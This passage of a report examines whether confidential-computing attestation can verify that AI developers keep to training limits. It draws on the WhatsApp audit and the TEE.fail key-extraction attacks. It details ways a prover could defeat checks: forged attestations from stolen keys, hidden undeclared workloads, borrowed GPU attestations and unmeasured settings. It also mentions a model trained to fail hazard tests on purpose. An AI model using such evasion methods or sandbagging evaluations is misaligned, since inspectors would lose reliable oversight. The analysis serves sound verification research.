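# Attestation when the party being checked owns the hardware: confidential computing and the verification of AI rules

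## What attestation proves and whom it was built to protect

Attestation is a way for a computer to give a distant party evidence about its hardware and software. A chip inside the computer signs a short statement, also called an attestation, using a secret key that should never leave the chip. The statement identifies the hardware and the software loaded on it. The receiver checks the signature and compares the statement with what it expected. Processor makers built the technique into server chips mainly for cloud computing, where a customer runs software on another company's machines and wants some assurance that the company's staff cannot read or change it.

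Researchers now want to use the same technique to check whether AI developers follow rules. States that agree to limit the training of powerful models would each need evidence that the others comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI chips could sign certificates recording which code and data produced a given model. In that setting, the prover, who must show compliance, owns and runs the hardware. The inspector, who wants the evidence, may be a treaty body, a regulator or an auditor.

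A developer might report a training run by naming the program that did the training, giving a hash of the dataset, and saying the run used 8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a little under an agreed limit of 10²⁴. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Without further evidence, the inspector has only the developer's word for all three claims.

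### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Attestation starts in the factory, where the maker gives each processor its own secret. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes how AMD's server processors combine this secret with the version numbers of their firmware, the low-level software that AMD supplies, to derive a signing key. This attestation key is therefore specific to one chip at one reported patch level. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

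A valid signature means little until the receiver knows whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder, and AMD issues certificates in a chain. Its root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies the individual chip's key, and that key signs the report. The receiver needs only AMD's root key beforehand. Intel's arrangement adds a small protected program that checks that the raw report came from the machine it runs on, then signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data-centre operators. The machine's owner must first register the machine with Intel.

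*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the internet standards body IETF, explains measured boot with a machine that starts in three stages. Code in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the bootloader, the program that finds and starts the operating system, and stores the result before handing over control. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. A tampered bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel, but it could not erase its own hash, which the read-only code stored before the bootloader ran.

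AMD's processors apply the same idea to a virtual machine, a whole computer run in software so that several can share one physical machine. The chip keeps a running hash and extends it with each page of memory that it loads. In slightly simplified form:

$$L_i = \text{Hash}(L_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{page}_i \,\|\, \text{metadata}_i)$$

The double bars mean that the pieces are joined end to end. Each value depends on the one before, so the last value, which is the measurement, depends on every page and on the order in which the pages were loaded.

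A genuine report can still be out of date. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes the exchange that guards against this. The relying party, meaning whoever will act on the report, opens a secure connection and sends an unpredictable number called a challenge. The machine passes the challenge to its trusted hardware, which gathers the measurements and signs them together with the challenge. The relying party can then recognize an old report because it would contain a different number.

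The relying party then checks the report. In Intel's version, it confirms that the signature traces back to Intel, that the firmware is at an acceptable patch level, that the measurements match the expected hashes, and that a free field contains the expected data, such as the challenge. The protected program fills this field before the report is signed, so it can also attach its results. AMD's field holds 64 bytes, enough for a hash of much longer data.

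*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses such a field to attest to a computation. A prover runs a public program *f* on a public input *x* and a secret input *s*, obtains *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), and places Hash(*x*, *r*) in the report. The paper concerns safety filters on AI agents, but its notation also fits the training run, where *f* is the training program, *s* is the dataset, *x* is the declared hash of the dataset plus the training settings, and *r* is a hash of the finished model plus a count of operations. The program must hash *s* itself and stop if the result doesn't match the declared hash. If every link holds, the inspector learns that this program, fed this dataset, produced this model in this many operations, without seeing the dataset or the model. A real run on thousands of chips would need evidence from all of them, perhaps with one machine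 collecting the others' reports, as Birkholz and colleagues describe for large network routers.

### Keeping the operator out

The measurement records what the machine loaded at launch. If somebody could rewrite the program in memory a second later, the record would be accurate but useless. Chip makers therefore pair attestation with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep code and data out of reach of whoever runs the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium says such an environment should give some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data or alter the data or code, and it counts the infrastructure's owner as a possible outsider. Confidential computing is the use of these environments, with attestation, to protect data during processing.

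Early versions protected single programs. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor decrypts the virtual machine's memory only inside itself and encrypts it again before it leaves. The hypervisor, the software an operator uses to create and manage virtual machines, still moves that memory around but can read only ciphertext.

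### Who relies on the report

When a developer rents machines for a training run, it writes the training program, computes the expected hash itself and uploads the dataset in encrypted form. Before releasing the decryption key, it challenges the rented machine and checks the attestation report, which protects it against the operator. If the developer instead owns the machines and sends the same report to an inspector, the developer becomes the operator, the inspector checks the report, and only the chip maker keeps its role.

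| | Cloud computing | Verification of AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the report | The developer, as customer | The inspector |
| Owns and runs the machine | The cloud provider | The developer, as prover |
| Suspected adversary | The provider's software and administrators, other customers | The developer, possibly with a state behind it |
| Wrote the attested program | The relying party | Usually the adversary |
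| Guards the building | The provider, whom the customer trusts to do so | The adversary |

On paper, the cloud column already allows for a hostile owner. Powell lists what AMD expects of an untrusted provider: it may run a malicious hypervisor, plug in malicious devices, or alter the customer's software before launch. AMD trusts it only to keep the machine running. But these are mostly software attacks. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft by the American research organisation MITRE for a continuous attestation framework, puts probing and similar physical attacks out of scope on the ground that the cloud provider's physical security prevents them. The provider is thus both the adversary who controls the hypervisor and the guard who keeps intruders away from the chips. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025)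 calls this a misalignment, since a customer cannot even tell from the attestation report which provider is guarding the chips.

The industry disagrees about which physical attacks confidential computing should withstand. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes basic ones, such as eavesdropping on the link between processor and memory, and excludes only those that require long or invasive work on the chip. It also concedes that it aims only to make attacks not "economically or logically viable", and that nation states may judge that differently. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets entirely. It is safer to plan around the vendors' position, because they decide what the chips defend against.

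ANSSI concludes that customers who think their provider may attack them should find a provider they trust, or use their own hardware in a building they control. An inspector cannot take that advice, because the prover owns the machines that need checking.

The theory of attestation does allow for a dishonest owner. In one use case in Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer hides an AI model inside devices that it sells, and the customer is a possible attacker. They require in many cases that an owner be unable to extract the signing keys. They also note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a relying party may trust a device on its own premises but distrust it on someone else's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the usual claim that trusted execution environments protect data even from the hardware's owner, but rates their use for governance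 on AI chips as needing research and development.

### What each guarantee assumes about the owner

The word "attested" covers six guarantees, and one can fail while the others hold. An inspector needs all six, but a cloud customer needs only some.

Genuineness is the guarantee that a real, unaltered device signed the statement. Everything else depends on it. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can get a new key certified, can produce valid reports for any software without having the chip. The developer in the example could then sign a report of a training run that never happened. MITRE assumes that signing keys stay secret. That may be reasonable for a cloud provider, which has a reputation to lose and no particular wish to take its own processors apart. A prover, however, has years of unsupervised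 access to the processors and a motive to extract the keys, and researchers have already extracted keys from genuine processors in the TEE.fail attack.

Attestation also relies on the chip's maker to certify that the keys are genuine. A cloud customer can usually treat the maker as neutral. In an agreement between the United States and China, the maker would probably be under one side's jurisdiction. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the unsolved problems of checking AI chips from within.

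Measurement guarantees that the machine loaded this software and no other. The designers expected a dishonest operator here, so the trusted hardware hashes what it receives when the untrusted host copies the program into memory. However, ANSSI notes that a host can add memory to a confidential virtual machine after launch and that the report does not reflect the addition. The usual remedy is to have the first, measured piece of software check the next piece before running it, and so on up the chain. An unmeasured configuration file can also change what a measured program does.

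A cloud customer wrote the program and knows what its hash stands for, but an inspector gets both the program and the expected hash from the party under suspicion. A training program that undercounts its own operations would still pass attestation. The inspector therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash, ideally by rebuilding the program from scratch. Gloria Z observes that full reproducibility of this kind is still uncommon and would be especially hard for the complex, closed software that runs AI models.

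Freshness, the guarantee that a statement is new and not a replay, depends least on the owner. The inspector picks the challenge, and if the key is safe, no prover can sign it in advance. But this shows only that the chip signed after the challenge existed, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in the report may be much older than the signature. That matters little to a cloud customer checking the state of a machine before sending it data, but the inspector wants to know about months of past training. To date the run itself, the inspector would need to issue challenges at intervals during the run, and the training program would have to work each one into an intermediate report. The machine's own clock is a poor substitute because in many trusted execution environments the only clock lies outside the protected area, where the owner can set it.

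Placement means that the statement comes from a known machine in a known place and known hands. Ordinary attestation does not provide this. According to ANSSI, a valid hardware signature alone shows only that a trusted execution environment somewhere generated the report. Rezabek and colleagues propose using an identifier unique to each Intel processor. Cloud providers would publish the identifiers of their machines, and customers would check that the one in their report is on the list. This suits the cloud, where the provider wants customers to know that the machine is in its guarded building, although Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that customers would still rely on the provider for physical protection. If the developer being checked draws up the list, the inspector has to trust the developer about where the machines are. The developer could answer every challenge from a few well-kept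 machines, and the inspector would not know where they are or what surrounds them.

Completeness is the guarantee that the declared workloads are all that the hardware ran. Cloud customers don't need it, since providers ordinarily rent the rest of the machine to other people, so the technology doesn't provide it. Gloria Z describes how an operator can run a virtual machine that follows none of the rules next to an attested one that follows them all. The two are isolated from each other, so the attested one can't detect the other. Where an AI accelerator offers attestation only in an optional mode, such as NVIDIA's confidential mode, the operator can also run unattested work on the same chip.

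Such hidden work needs only a small share of a data centre's capacity. Gloria Z takes a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and supposes that 1 per cent of the capacity goes undeclared. That is 10¹⁷ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, sets its strict threshold at 10²⁴ operations. The developer in the example could attest truthfully to its run of 8 × 10²³ operations and complete a larger one in the same building.

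Baker and colleagues divide this problem into undeclared work at known data centres and undeclared data centres. For the first, they outline chips that would be permanently unable to start without approved software, so that a prover could not skip or delete a certificate. They think current chips are unlikely to be secure enough for this and note that millions might need replacing. MITRE's simpler defence against missing reports is to treat a machine as untrusted if it stops reporting for too long. This works for machines the inspector already knows about.

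### Isolation changes direction

Isolation means that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter what runs inside the isolated environment. For a cloud customer, both protections serve the same purpose of keeping its data and code safe from the provider.

In verification, the bars on reading and altering a program's memory serve different purposes. A developer that trains its own model on its own machine already has the dataset, the program and the model, so the bar on reading is needed only to keep the signing key secret. The bar on altering still matters, but it now protects the inspector. If the developer could change the program's memory during the run, for instance to reset the count of operations, the launch measurement would no longer describe the running program, and the chip would still sign the false count.

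Secrecy matters again when the inspector has confidential material of its own. Agreements on AI may require more than an account of training. Baker and colleagues give the example of tests that measure how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. A developer that saw the questions beforehand could train the model to fail them on purpose and so appear harmless. If the test runs on the developer's hardware, the questions have to stay hidden from the developer.

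The inspector is in the same position as a cloud customer, but the machine's owner is a far greater threat. The technology's record is not encouraging even under milder conditions. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium explains that even without a break-in, a program's power use or running time can reveal the secrets it is handling, and the machine's owner is well placed to measure both. The inspector might not find out, because such a leak doesn't change the measured software. The report would still pass every check, and the inspector might keep using questions that the developer had already read.

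## Private AI services: an owner proving that it cannot look

WhatsApp encrypts messages on the sender's phone and decrypts them on the recipient's, so Meta, which owns the service, cannot read them. Phones are too weak to run the larger language models, however, and if a model on Meta's servers summarises a user's unread messages, Meta would ordinarily see them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes running the model inside confidential virtual machines on those servers to prevent this. The user's phone checks an attestation before it sends any messages.

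Apple introduced a similar service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. Google has Private AI Compute, and the company Tinfoil offers a private chat service. In each case the company that controls the machines must convince outsiders who may not trust it, as a prover must convince an inspector. But the company's claim is narrower than a prover's, because users only want to know that nobody at the company can read their data, not what else the machines do.

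### One request, step by step

A phone running WhatsApp obtains an anonymous credential, a token showing that the phone belongs to a genuine user without revealing which one. It then sends its request through a relay run by Fastly, a network company. The relay removes the phone's internet address, so Meta's gateway picks a confidential virtual machine without receiving the user's identity.

The virtual machine creates a new key pair and requests an attestation report from its AMD processor that covers both the public key and the phone's challenge. If the report didn't cover the key, Meta could show the phone a report from a protected machine and then receive the messages on an unprotected one.

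The phone checks AMD's signature, the firmware's patch level and the machine's security settings. It also checks for a signature from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirming that the measurement appears in a log of Meta's software releases. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages. Otherwise, it encrypts the messages so only that virtual machine can read them.

### Public logs and reproducible builds

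Users cannot tell from a hash whether the program behind it keeps their messages secret, so Meta promises to release the logged binaries (the compiled programs) for researchers to examine. Meta cannot secretly give one person a special version, because that person's phone would reject a measurement that Cloudflare had not logged. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) examined the design for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. They call the intended standard "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a while, as long as somebody is likely to discover it.

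An inspector could also use such a log, since it is a dated record of every version a developer has put into service. But the inspector would have to trust the log's keeper. Hess and colleagues point out that Cloudflare could show different histories to different readers, because nothing ties each entry to the one before. They recommend a running hash like the one AMD's chips use for the launch measurement. Two readers could then compare the latest hash to check whether they had seen the same history.

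Meta replied that an attack would require two separate companies to cooperate, and promised a cryptographic check in future versions. The October 2026 revision of its paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party". Meta's reply would not reassure a treaty partner, because both companies are American and their government could pressure both if it wanted to cheat. An inspector would need the chained log, with copies outside the developer's country.

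A log entry identifies a binary, which is much harder to read than source code. Tinfoil notes in its documentation that the log alone does not prove that the binary matches the published source, so the company uses a reproducible build. It fixes every build input so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file, byte for byte, and therefore the same measurement. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* says the company also fixes the version of the boot firmware, the first code that runs in the virtual machine.

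An inspector could use reproducible builds as they are, because rebuilding a program gives the same result whoever owns the hardware. A developer that won't publish its source code could show it to the inspector in confidence. The inspector would still have to read the code, because a program can be measured correctly and still be designed to pass data on. For example, WhatsApp's optional web search sends up to five short queries per request, in plain text, from the protected machine to Meta's ordinary servers.

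Meta does not release its models or its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives the models) because, it says, they contain no executable code. That is reasonable when the aim is privacy, which depends mainly on the surrounding software. But an inspector who wants to know whether a data centre runs only permitted models needs what Meta withholds. The log does include the models' hashes, so Meta could let an inspector examine a model privately and compare its hash with the logged one.

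### Device checks, relays and hardware lists

Who performs the check also matters. Tinfoil (2025) describes a chat service in which all verification happens on the user's side. In WhatsApp, the app does the checking, but Meta writes the app. Users can export a record of the attestations their phones received and have someone else examine it, although this feature is off by default. An inspector could write its own checking software instead of relying on the owner's.

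The consequence of a failed check is harder to reproduce when an inspector is verifying a training run. In a private AI service, the phone sends the data that the service needs only after the machine passes. A developer training its own model on its own data needs nothing from the inspector, so the run can continue whether or not the machine attests. The inspector would have similar leverage only if it supplied something the run required, such as a licence key.

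The relay serves a requirement that Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* calls non-targetability, which means that nobody should be able to target a particular user without attacking the whole system. If Meta could recognise one person's requests, it could send them to a compromised machine while sending everyone else's, including researchers' test requests, to uncompromised ones. The protection depends on Fastly keeping addresses from Meta, as its contract requires. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, which also uses a relay. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the firm found that timing could unmask users of the relay under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users adds noise.

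An inspector could also use non-targetability. A developer that knows which requests come from the inspector can send them only to machines that follow the rules. If the inspector instead opened an ordinary account and sent its requests through the relay, the developer would have to keep every machine compliant or risk being caught. This works only for services with many customers, because the inspector's requests must blend in with theirs, so it can't be used to check a training run.

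The companies also try to control which hardware joins the service. In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple roots the attestation in at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough to forge it. Apple expected to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer.

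This arrangement comes closer to inspection than the others because Apple keeps the ledger and Google owns the machines. But Google gains nothing by leaving a machine off the ledger, whereas a developer with a secret cluster would never enrol it. The ledger would still be accurate about the machines it listed.

Google's own service runs its language models on TPUs, Google's AI chips, whose protections Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE", or trusted execution environment. For that part of the system, Google designs the chip, runs the machine and writes the software. Attestation usually relies on an independent chip maker, but here there is none, so an inspector checking Google would be relying on Google's own root of trust.

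### What the auditors found in WhatsApp's design

Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent twelve engineer-weeks reviewing Private Processing in February 2025, before its launch. They had the source code and access to deployed machines. Their threat model included Meta insiders with physical access, but they did not test physical attacks. They reported 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Meta eventually resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight it left unresolved were all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits wrote in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, since the full review lists two high-severity problems as only partly resolved.

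Two of the most serious problems were gaps in the measurement. First, the virtual machine loaded a settings file from its host after the processor had taken the measurement. An insider could change those settings to make the machine run other code, which could then copy out users' messages, and the phone would still receive a valid report with the expected hash. Second, the measurement left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is attached. The host supplied these tables, so false ones could give an invented device access to protected memory.

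Neither attack required breaking AMD's cryptography. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings with restricted values, and its measurement covers a hash of the hardware tables.

An inspector would face the same weakness more directly. A setting in an unmeasured file might control whether a training program counts its operations. The developer could then switch the counter off, and an inspector who reviewed the source and rebuilt the program would still find the right hash in every report. Gloria Z considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and gives Tinfoil's design as one remedy. Tinfoil's measured start-up command includes a commitment to a configuration file. A small boot program then enforces that file, collects attestations from attached devices such as AI accelerators, and adds the results to the signed report.

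WhatsApp's design originally lacked that last step. It switched the NVIDIA accelerators into confidential mode but did not verify that they were in it, so a fake device could have posed as a protected accelerator and recorded the data. Meta has since added the check. The check would matter even more to an inspector, because accelerators do most of the arithmetic in a training run and the main processor's report alone would reveal little about the run.

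The hash of a private package, such as a set of model files, covered the contents of the files but not their names. An insider could therefore swap the names so that the machine loaded a file that reviewers had dismissed as irrelevant. Meta left this measurement problem unfixed, citing its code reviews and access controls. A treaty that identified models by their hashes would need to fix it, since two packages that behave differently could otherwise have the same hash.

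Phones also had no way to check that a report was fresh, because reports did not include a challenge from the phone. Somebody who compromised a machine once could reuse its report and key to impersonate it indefinitely. Phones also accepted the patch level that the firmware reported for itself instead of checking it against AMD's certificate. Meta fixed both problems. Its current design adds a clock that the host cannot set. The processor counts elapsed time, and the virtual machine gets the starting time from an authenticated network time service. An inspector could use such a clock to date the records of a training run.

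The placement problem was harder to fix. WhatsApp's phones originally accepted a valid report from any AMD processor, wherever it was. Researchers had already extracted keys from some older processors, the keys were freely available online, and AMD still issued certificates for those chips. An insider with one of these keys could have sent the phones a valid report without using a protected machine. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised processors in a log. Hess and colleagues consider this a partial fix, because Meta records each processor's identity when it is enrolled. The log can reveal a later change of processor, but not whether someone tampered with the chip before enrolment. They recommend documenting the chain of custody and sealing the machines.

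The lack of reproducible builds is the other high-severity problem that Meta only partly resolved. When the audit began, Meta's staff compiled the boot firmware by hand, and a single engineer could have added a change that nobody was likely to notice. Meta has since automated its builds and tied every binary to recorded source code or a recorded hash. This helps Meta catch a dishonest employee, but outsiders still cannot rebuild the whole image.

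Several of Meta's answers share that limit. Access controls, code reviews and records of who built what protect an honest company from dishonest staff. In treaty verification the company may be the adversary, and then its internal controls give an inspector no assurance. The new challenge, the patch-level check and the hash of the hardware tables are more useful to an inspector, because the inspector's own software can confirm them in each report.

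### Borrowing the product for a treaty

Gloria Z, writing in June 2026 as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance programme, argues that treaty checks could develop from these services. Companies are already building much of the necessary technology because customers want privacy, whereas governments would struggle to impose costly verification on very rich companies, especially quickly. A phone that checks a server's attestation does almost the same job as an auditor. For the phone's check to be meaningful, the company must also open its software to review and extend protection from processors to accelerators. An auditor needs the company to do both as well.

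On this view, a treaty would mostly add requirements to software that companies already attest. The software could pass every request through safety filters, record the computing resources used and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. An auditor could confirm, without reading anybody's conversations, that this software was running. If every chip in a data centre had to attest to running it, the declarations might even be complete for that site.

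Gloria Z acknowledges that an undeclared second virtual machine, as described earlier, would escape these checks, and that nobody has a settled method of accounting for all of a data centre's capacity. She also sees the chip vendors' custody of the signing keys as a serious weakness. She still thinks the approach is worth pursuing, because many of the remaining flaws are ordinary engineering problems that commercial demand gives companies a reason to fix.

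That demand disciplines a company only as long as honesty pays. Suppose that deceiving the other side brings a gain *G*, that discovery would cost *L*, and that the chance of discovery is *p*. Deception is a bad bet when

$$pL > G$$

If cheating has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the loss from being caught must be more than ten times the gain to deter it. A messaging company may well meet this condition, because it would learn something from reading people's message summaries but could lose a great many users if they found out. A state that secretly trains a more powerful model than its rivals may gain far more. It may also lose less, because the other parties would have to punish a state that already has the model. A company's good record on privacy is therefore weak evidence that it, or its government, would keep to a treaty.

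Late discovery is also less useful for verifying AI rules than for private messaging. Meta may run a binary before publishing it, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that a vendor has not yet made public. A messaging company would still have to answer to its users afterwards. But a 90-day delay would cover more than three quarters of the hidden training run described earlier, which would need about 116 days, so an inspector would have to see the software before it ran.

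Companies also gain little from defending against attacks that only a state would attempt, as Gloria Z concedes. Meta treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope. It also accepts unencrypted links between NVIDIA's H100 accelerators, partly because nobody sells equipment that can tap them, though a state could build such equipment. Gloria Z adds that an attacker might first look for complacency, such as neglected updates or ignored key revocations.

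Customers' wishes can conflict with inspection. Private Processing does not keep messages after a session ends and lets only approved log entries leave the machine, whereas an inspector wants lasting records. Gloria Z's log of summaries might satisfy both, but customers have no obvious reason to pay for it. The services also run finished models for the public, while verifying a limit on training requires evidence about training runs. A developer that trains on its own machines has no outside customer demanding that evidence.

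The argument better supports reusing the engineering. Commercial demand funded both a review that found serious flaws before WhatsApp's service launched and Apple's use of more than one root of trust. A treaty body could adopt reproducible builds and fully measured settings without relying on any company's fear of losing customers. Apple's approach of using independent vendors would need more change. Intel, NVIDIA and Google are separate businesses but all American, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely solely on vendors from one country.

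## TEE.fail: signing keys taken from genuine processors

The leaked AMD keys that troubled WhatsApp's auditors came from older processors, but signing keys can also be taken from current, fully patched ones. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik reported in *TEE.fail* that they had taken a signing key from a genuine Intel server processor that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They used the key to sign attestations for software that ran with no hardware protection, and the attestations passed. Accepting only up-to-date machines is therefore not enough to keep a relying party safe.

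The equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers also needed access to the server's memory and control of its operating system. An outsider would struggle to get these in a guarded data centre, but a prover that owns the server already has both.

### Three attacks in one autumn

TEE.fail was the third attack that autumn on the link between a processor and its memory, after two that researchers disclosed at the end of September. In one of them, Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a module costing less than 50 euros to extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven says the attack can leave no trace, so an inspector who arrives afterwards may not be able to detect it.

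In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted the attestation key from Intel SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the time as under 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, and received the secret on which that privacy depends.

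Those two attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the problem extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, which use the newer DDR5. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article, that TEE.fail worked on every Intel processor that then supported TDX, the technology behind Intel's confidential virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors.

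Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind. A state could have paid that, so the lower price matters more to a company acting alone and to anyone who wants to repeat the attack on many servers. Goodin says the attack takes three minutes, while the Ritual engineer says about fifteen.

All three attacks exploit the same design choice in the memory encryption. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and the encryption does not reliably detect when someone has altered the data or replaced it with an older copy.

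Goodin recounts that Intel first put SGX in personal computers, to stop their users from copying films and other protected content. The early design therefore treated the machine's owner as an opponent. Those chips encrypted at most 256 megabytes of memory, little enough to use a stronger encryption method whose output changes each time. Intel gave up part of that protection when it moved SGX into data centres, because servers must often encrypt terabytes and the stronger method would slow them badly.

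### How far a stolen key reaches

In Intel's certificate chain, each machine's provisioning certification key certifies the attestation keys that sign the machine's reports. Somebody who steals only an attestation key can forge reports until the machine replaces it. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key, so they could certify their own new attestation keys, each with a valid chain back to Intel. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forged reports passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

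A stolen key does more damage the higher it sits in the chain. Intel's root key would let a thief forge reports for every machine that Intel has certified. TEE.fail did not expose that key. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the maker also knows each chip's attestation key or the secret behind it. A government could get those secrets without opening a server if it could compel the maker to hand them over.

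Sakurai names Intel's SGX and TDX as designs that hold the attestation key in main memory, where an attack like TEE.fail can reach it. On AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. Losing such keys is still serious, because anyone who took the private key of one of WhatsApp's virtual machines, for example, could pose as that machine behind a genuine report. AMD's own keys are not always safe either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the root secret behind them from an earlier generation of processors.

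Anyone with a stolen key can sign reports on any computer, even one with another maker's processor. If an inspector does not check which processor each report names, a prover could open one server, take its key, and sign reports for a thousand others that are running something else or do not exist.

Damage spreads in a similar way when machines share a secret. Secret Network's validating computers all held the same master key, so Chuang and colleagues could expose the whole network's transactions by compromising one computer. An inspector who loaded the same confidential test questions onto many of a prover's machines would run the same risk.

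An inspector who can't be sure the processor is genuine can't rely on the attestation for measurement, freshness or isolation either. Whoever holds the signing key can enter any measurement, sign the inspector's newest challenge within seconds, and describe a protected environment that nobody switched on.

### Borrowing an accelerator's attestation

Most AI accelerators are graphics processors, or GPUs. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment. It relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor for the measurements and attestations needed to establish trust. Someone who can forge the main processor's report can therefore falsely claim that the host is protected.

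Chuang and colleagues still needed an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU, so they took one from a different computer and presented it as their own. It passed because, as Goodin reports, NVIDIA's attestation did not bind the GPU to a particular virtual machine. They could then run two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, without hardware protection while both passed NVIDIA's checks. The researchers pointed out that they did not have to own a GPU to do this.

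A prover would own many GPUs, which makes borrowing attestations easier. It could keep one GPU in the approved state and use its attestations for a hall full of others. Every report would come from a genuine NVIDIA GPU, so an inspector who checked only for that would miss the substitution. To catch it, the inspector would have to record which GPU signed each report and reject repeats.

### What the vendors promise

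In its announcement about TEE.fail, Intel maintained its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. But TEE.fail had just defeated TDX, which leaves mainly the physical controls.

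Goodin found that all three companies exclude physical attacks from what their technology is meant to withstand, but that none says so prominently. NVIDIA had even advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Intel (2026) is more precise in a technical paper on its memory protections. Against physical attacks, it promises only partial confidentiality, no protection against the replay of old data, and integrity protection that is partial in one operating mode and absent in the other. The partial confidentiality holds only against someone who sees the encrypted memory once, but an owner can look at it repeatedly.

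In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objects to the exclusion of physical attacks, arguing that physical access is exactly what these environments are supposed to withstand. The vendors' technical documents do not support his claim, but an inspector does need that protection. At a prover's data centre, the guards the vendors rely on would keep inspectors out while the prover's own engineers worked on the machines.

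Newer chips have not solved the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) can alter the memory encryption on existing processors. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another low-cost attack on servers with DDR5 memory. The attack interferes with confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD platforms and can forge Intel TDX attestations. The paper traces it to the same missing protection against old data that Intel's paper acknowledges.

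Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon, apparently for its Versal line of adaptable chips and not for its server processors. Protecting the silicon would still leave open whether the memory outside it is protected.

Intel is retiring SGX. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reports that the Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include it. TDX will remain, but its attestation has so far depended on an SGX program that holds the provisioning certification key. Intel will need to replace that program, and could protect the key better by choosing a replacement that keeps it out of main memory. But Chuang and colleagues warn that securing Intel's signing programs would not be enough, because an attacker could still take secrets directly from the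 protected workload.

Cost is the main obstacle to a full repair. Intel's spokesman told Goodin that complete memory protection would bring significant trade-offs in total cost of ownership. Cloud customers have little reason to pay for it while guards already protect the servers, so a treaty might have to require different processors and fund them.

### A training run that never happened

A forged record is most useful to a developer as cover for secretly training a forbidden model. A data centre that uses a lot of electricity but reports no work would attract suspicion, so the developer needs some permitted work to account for the time.

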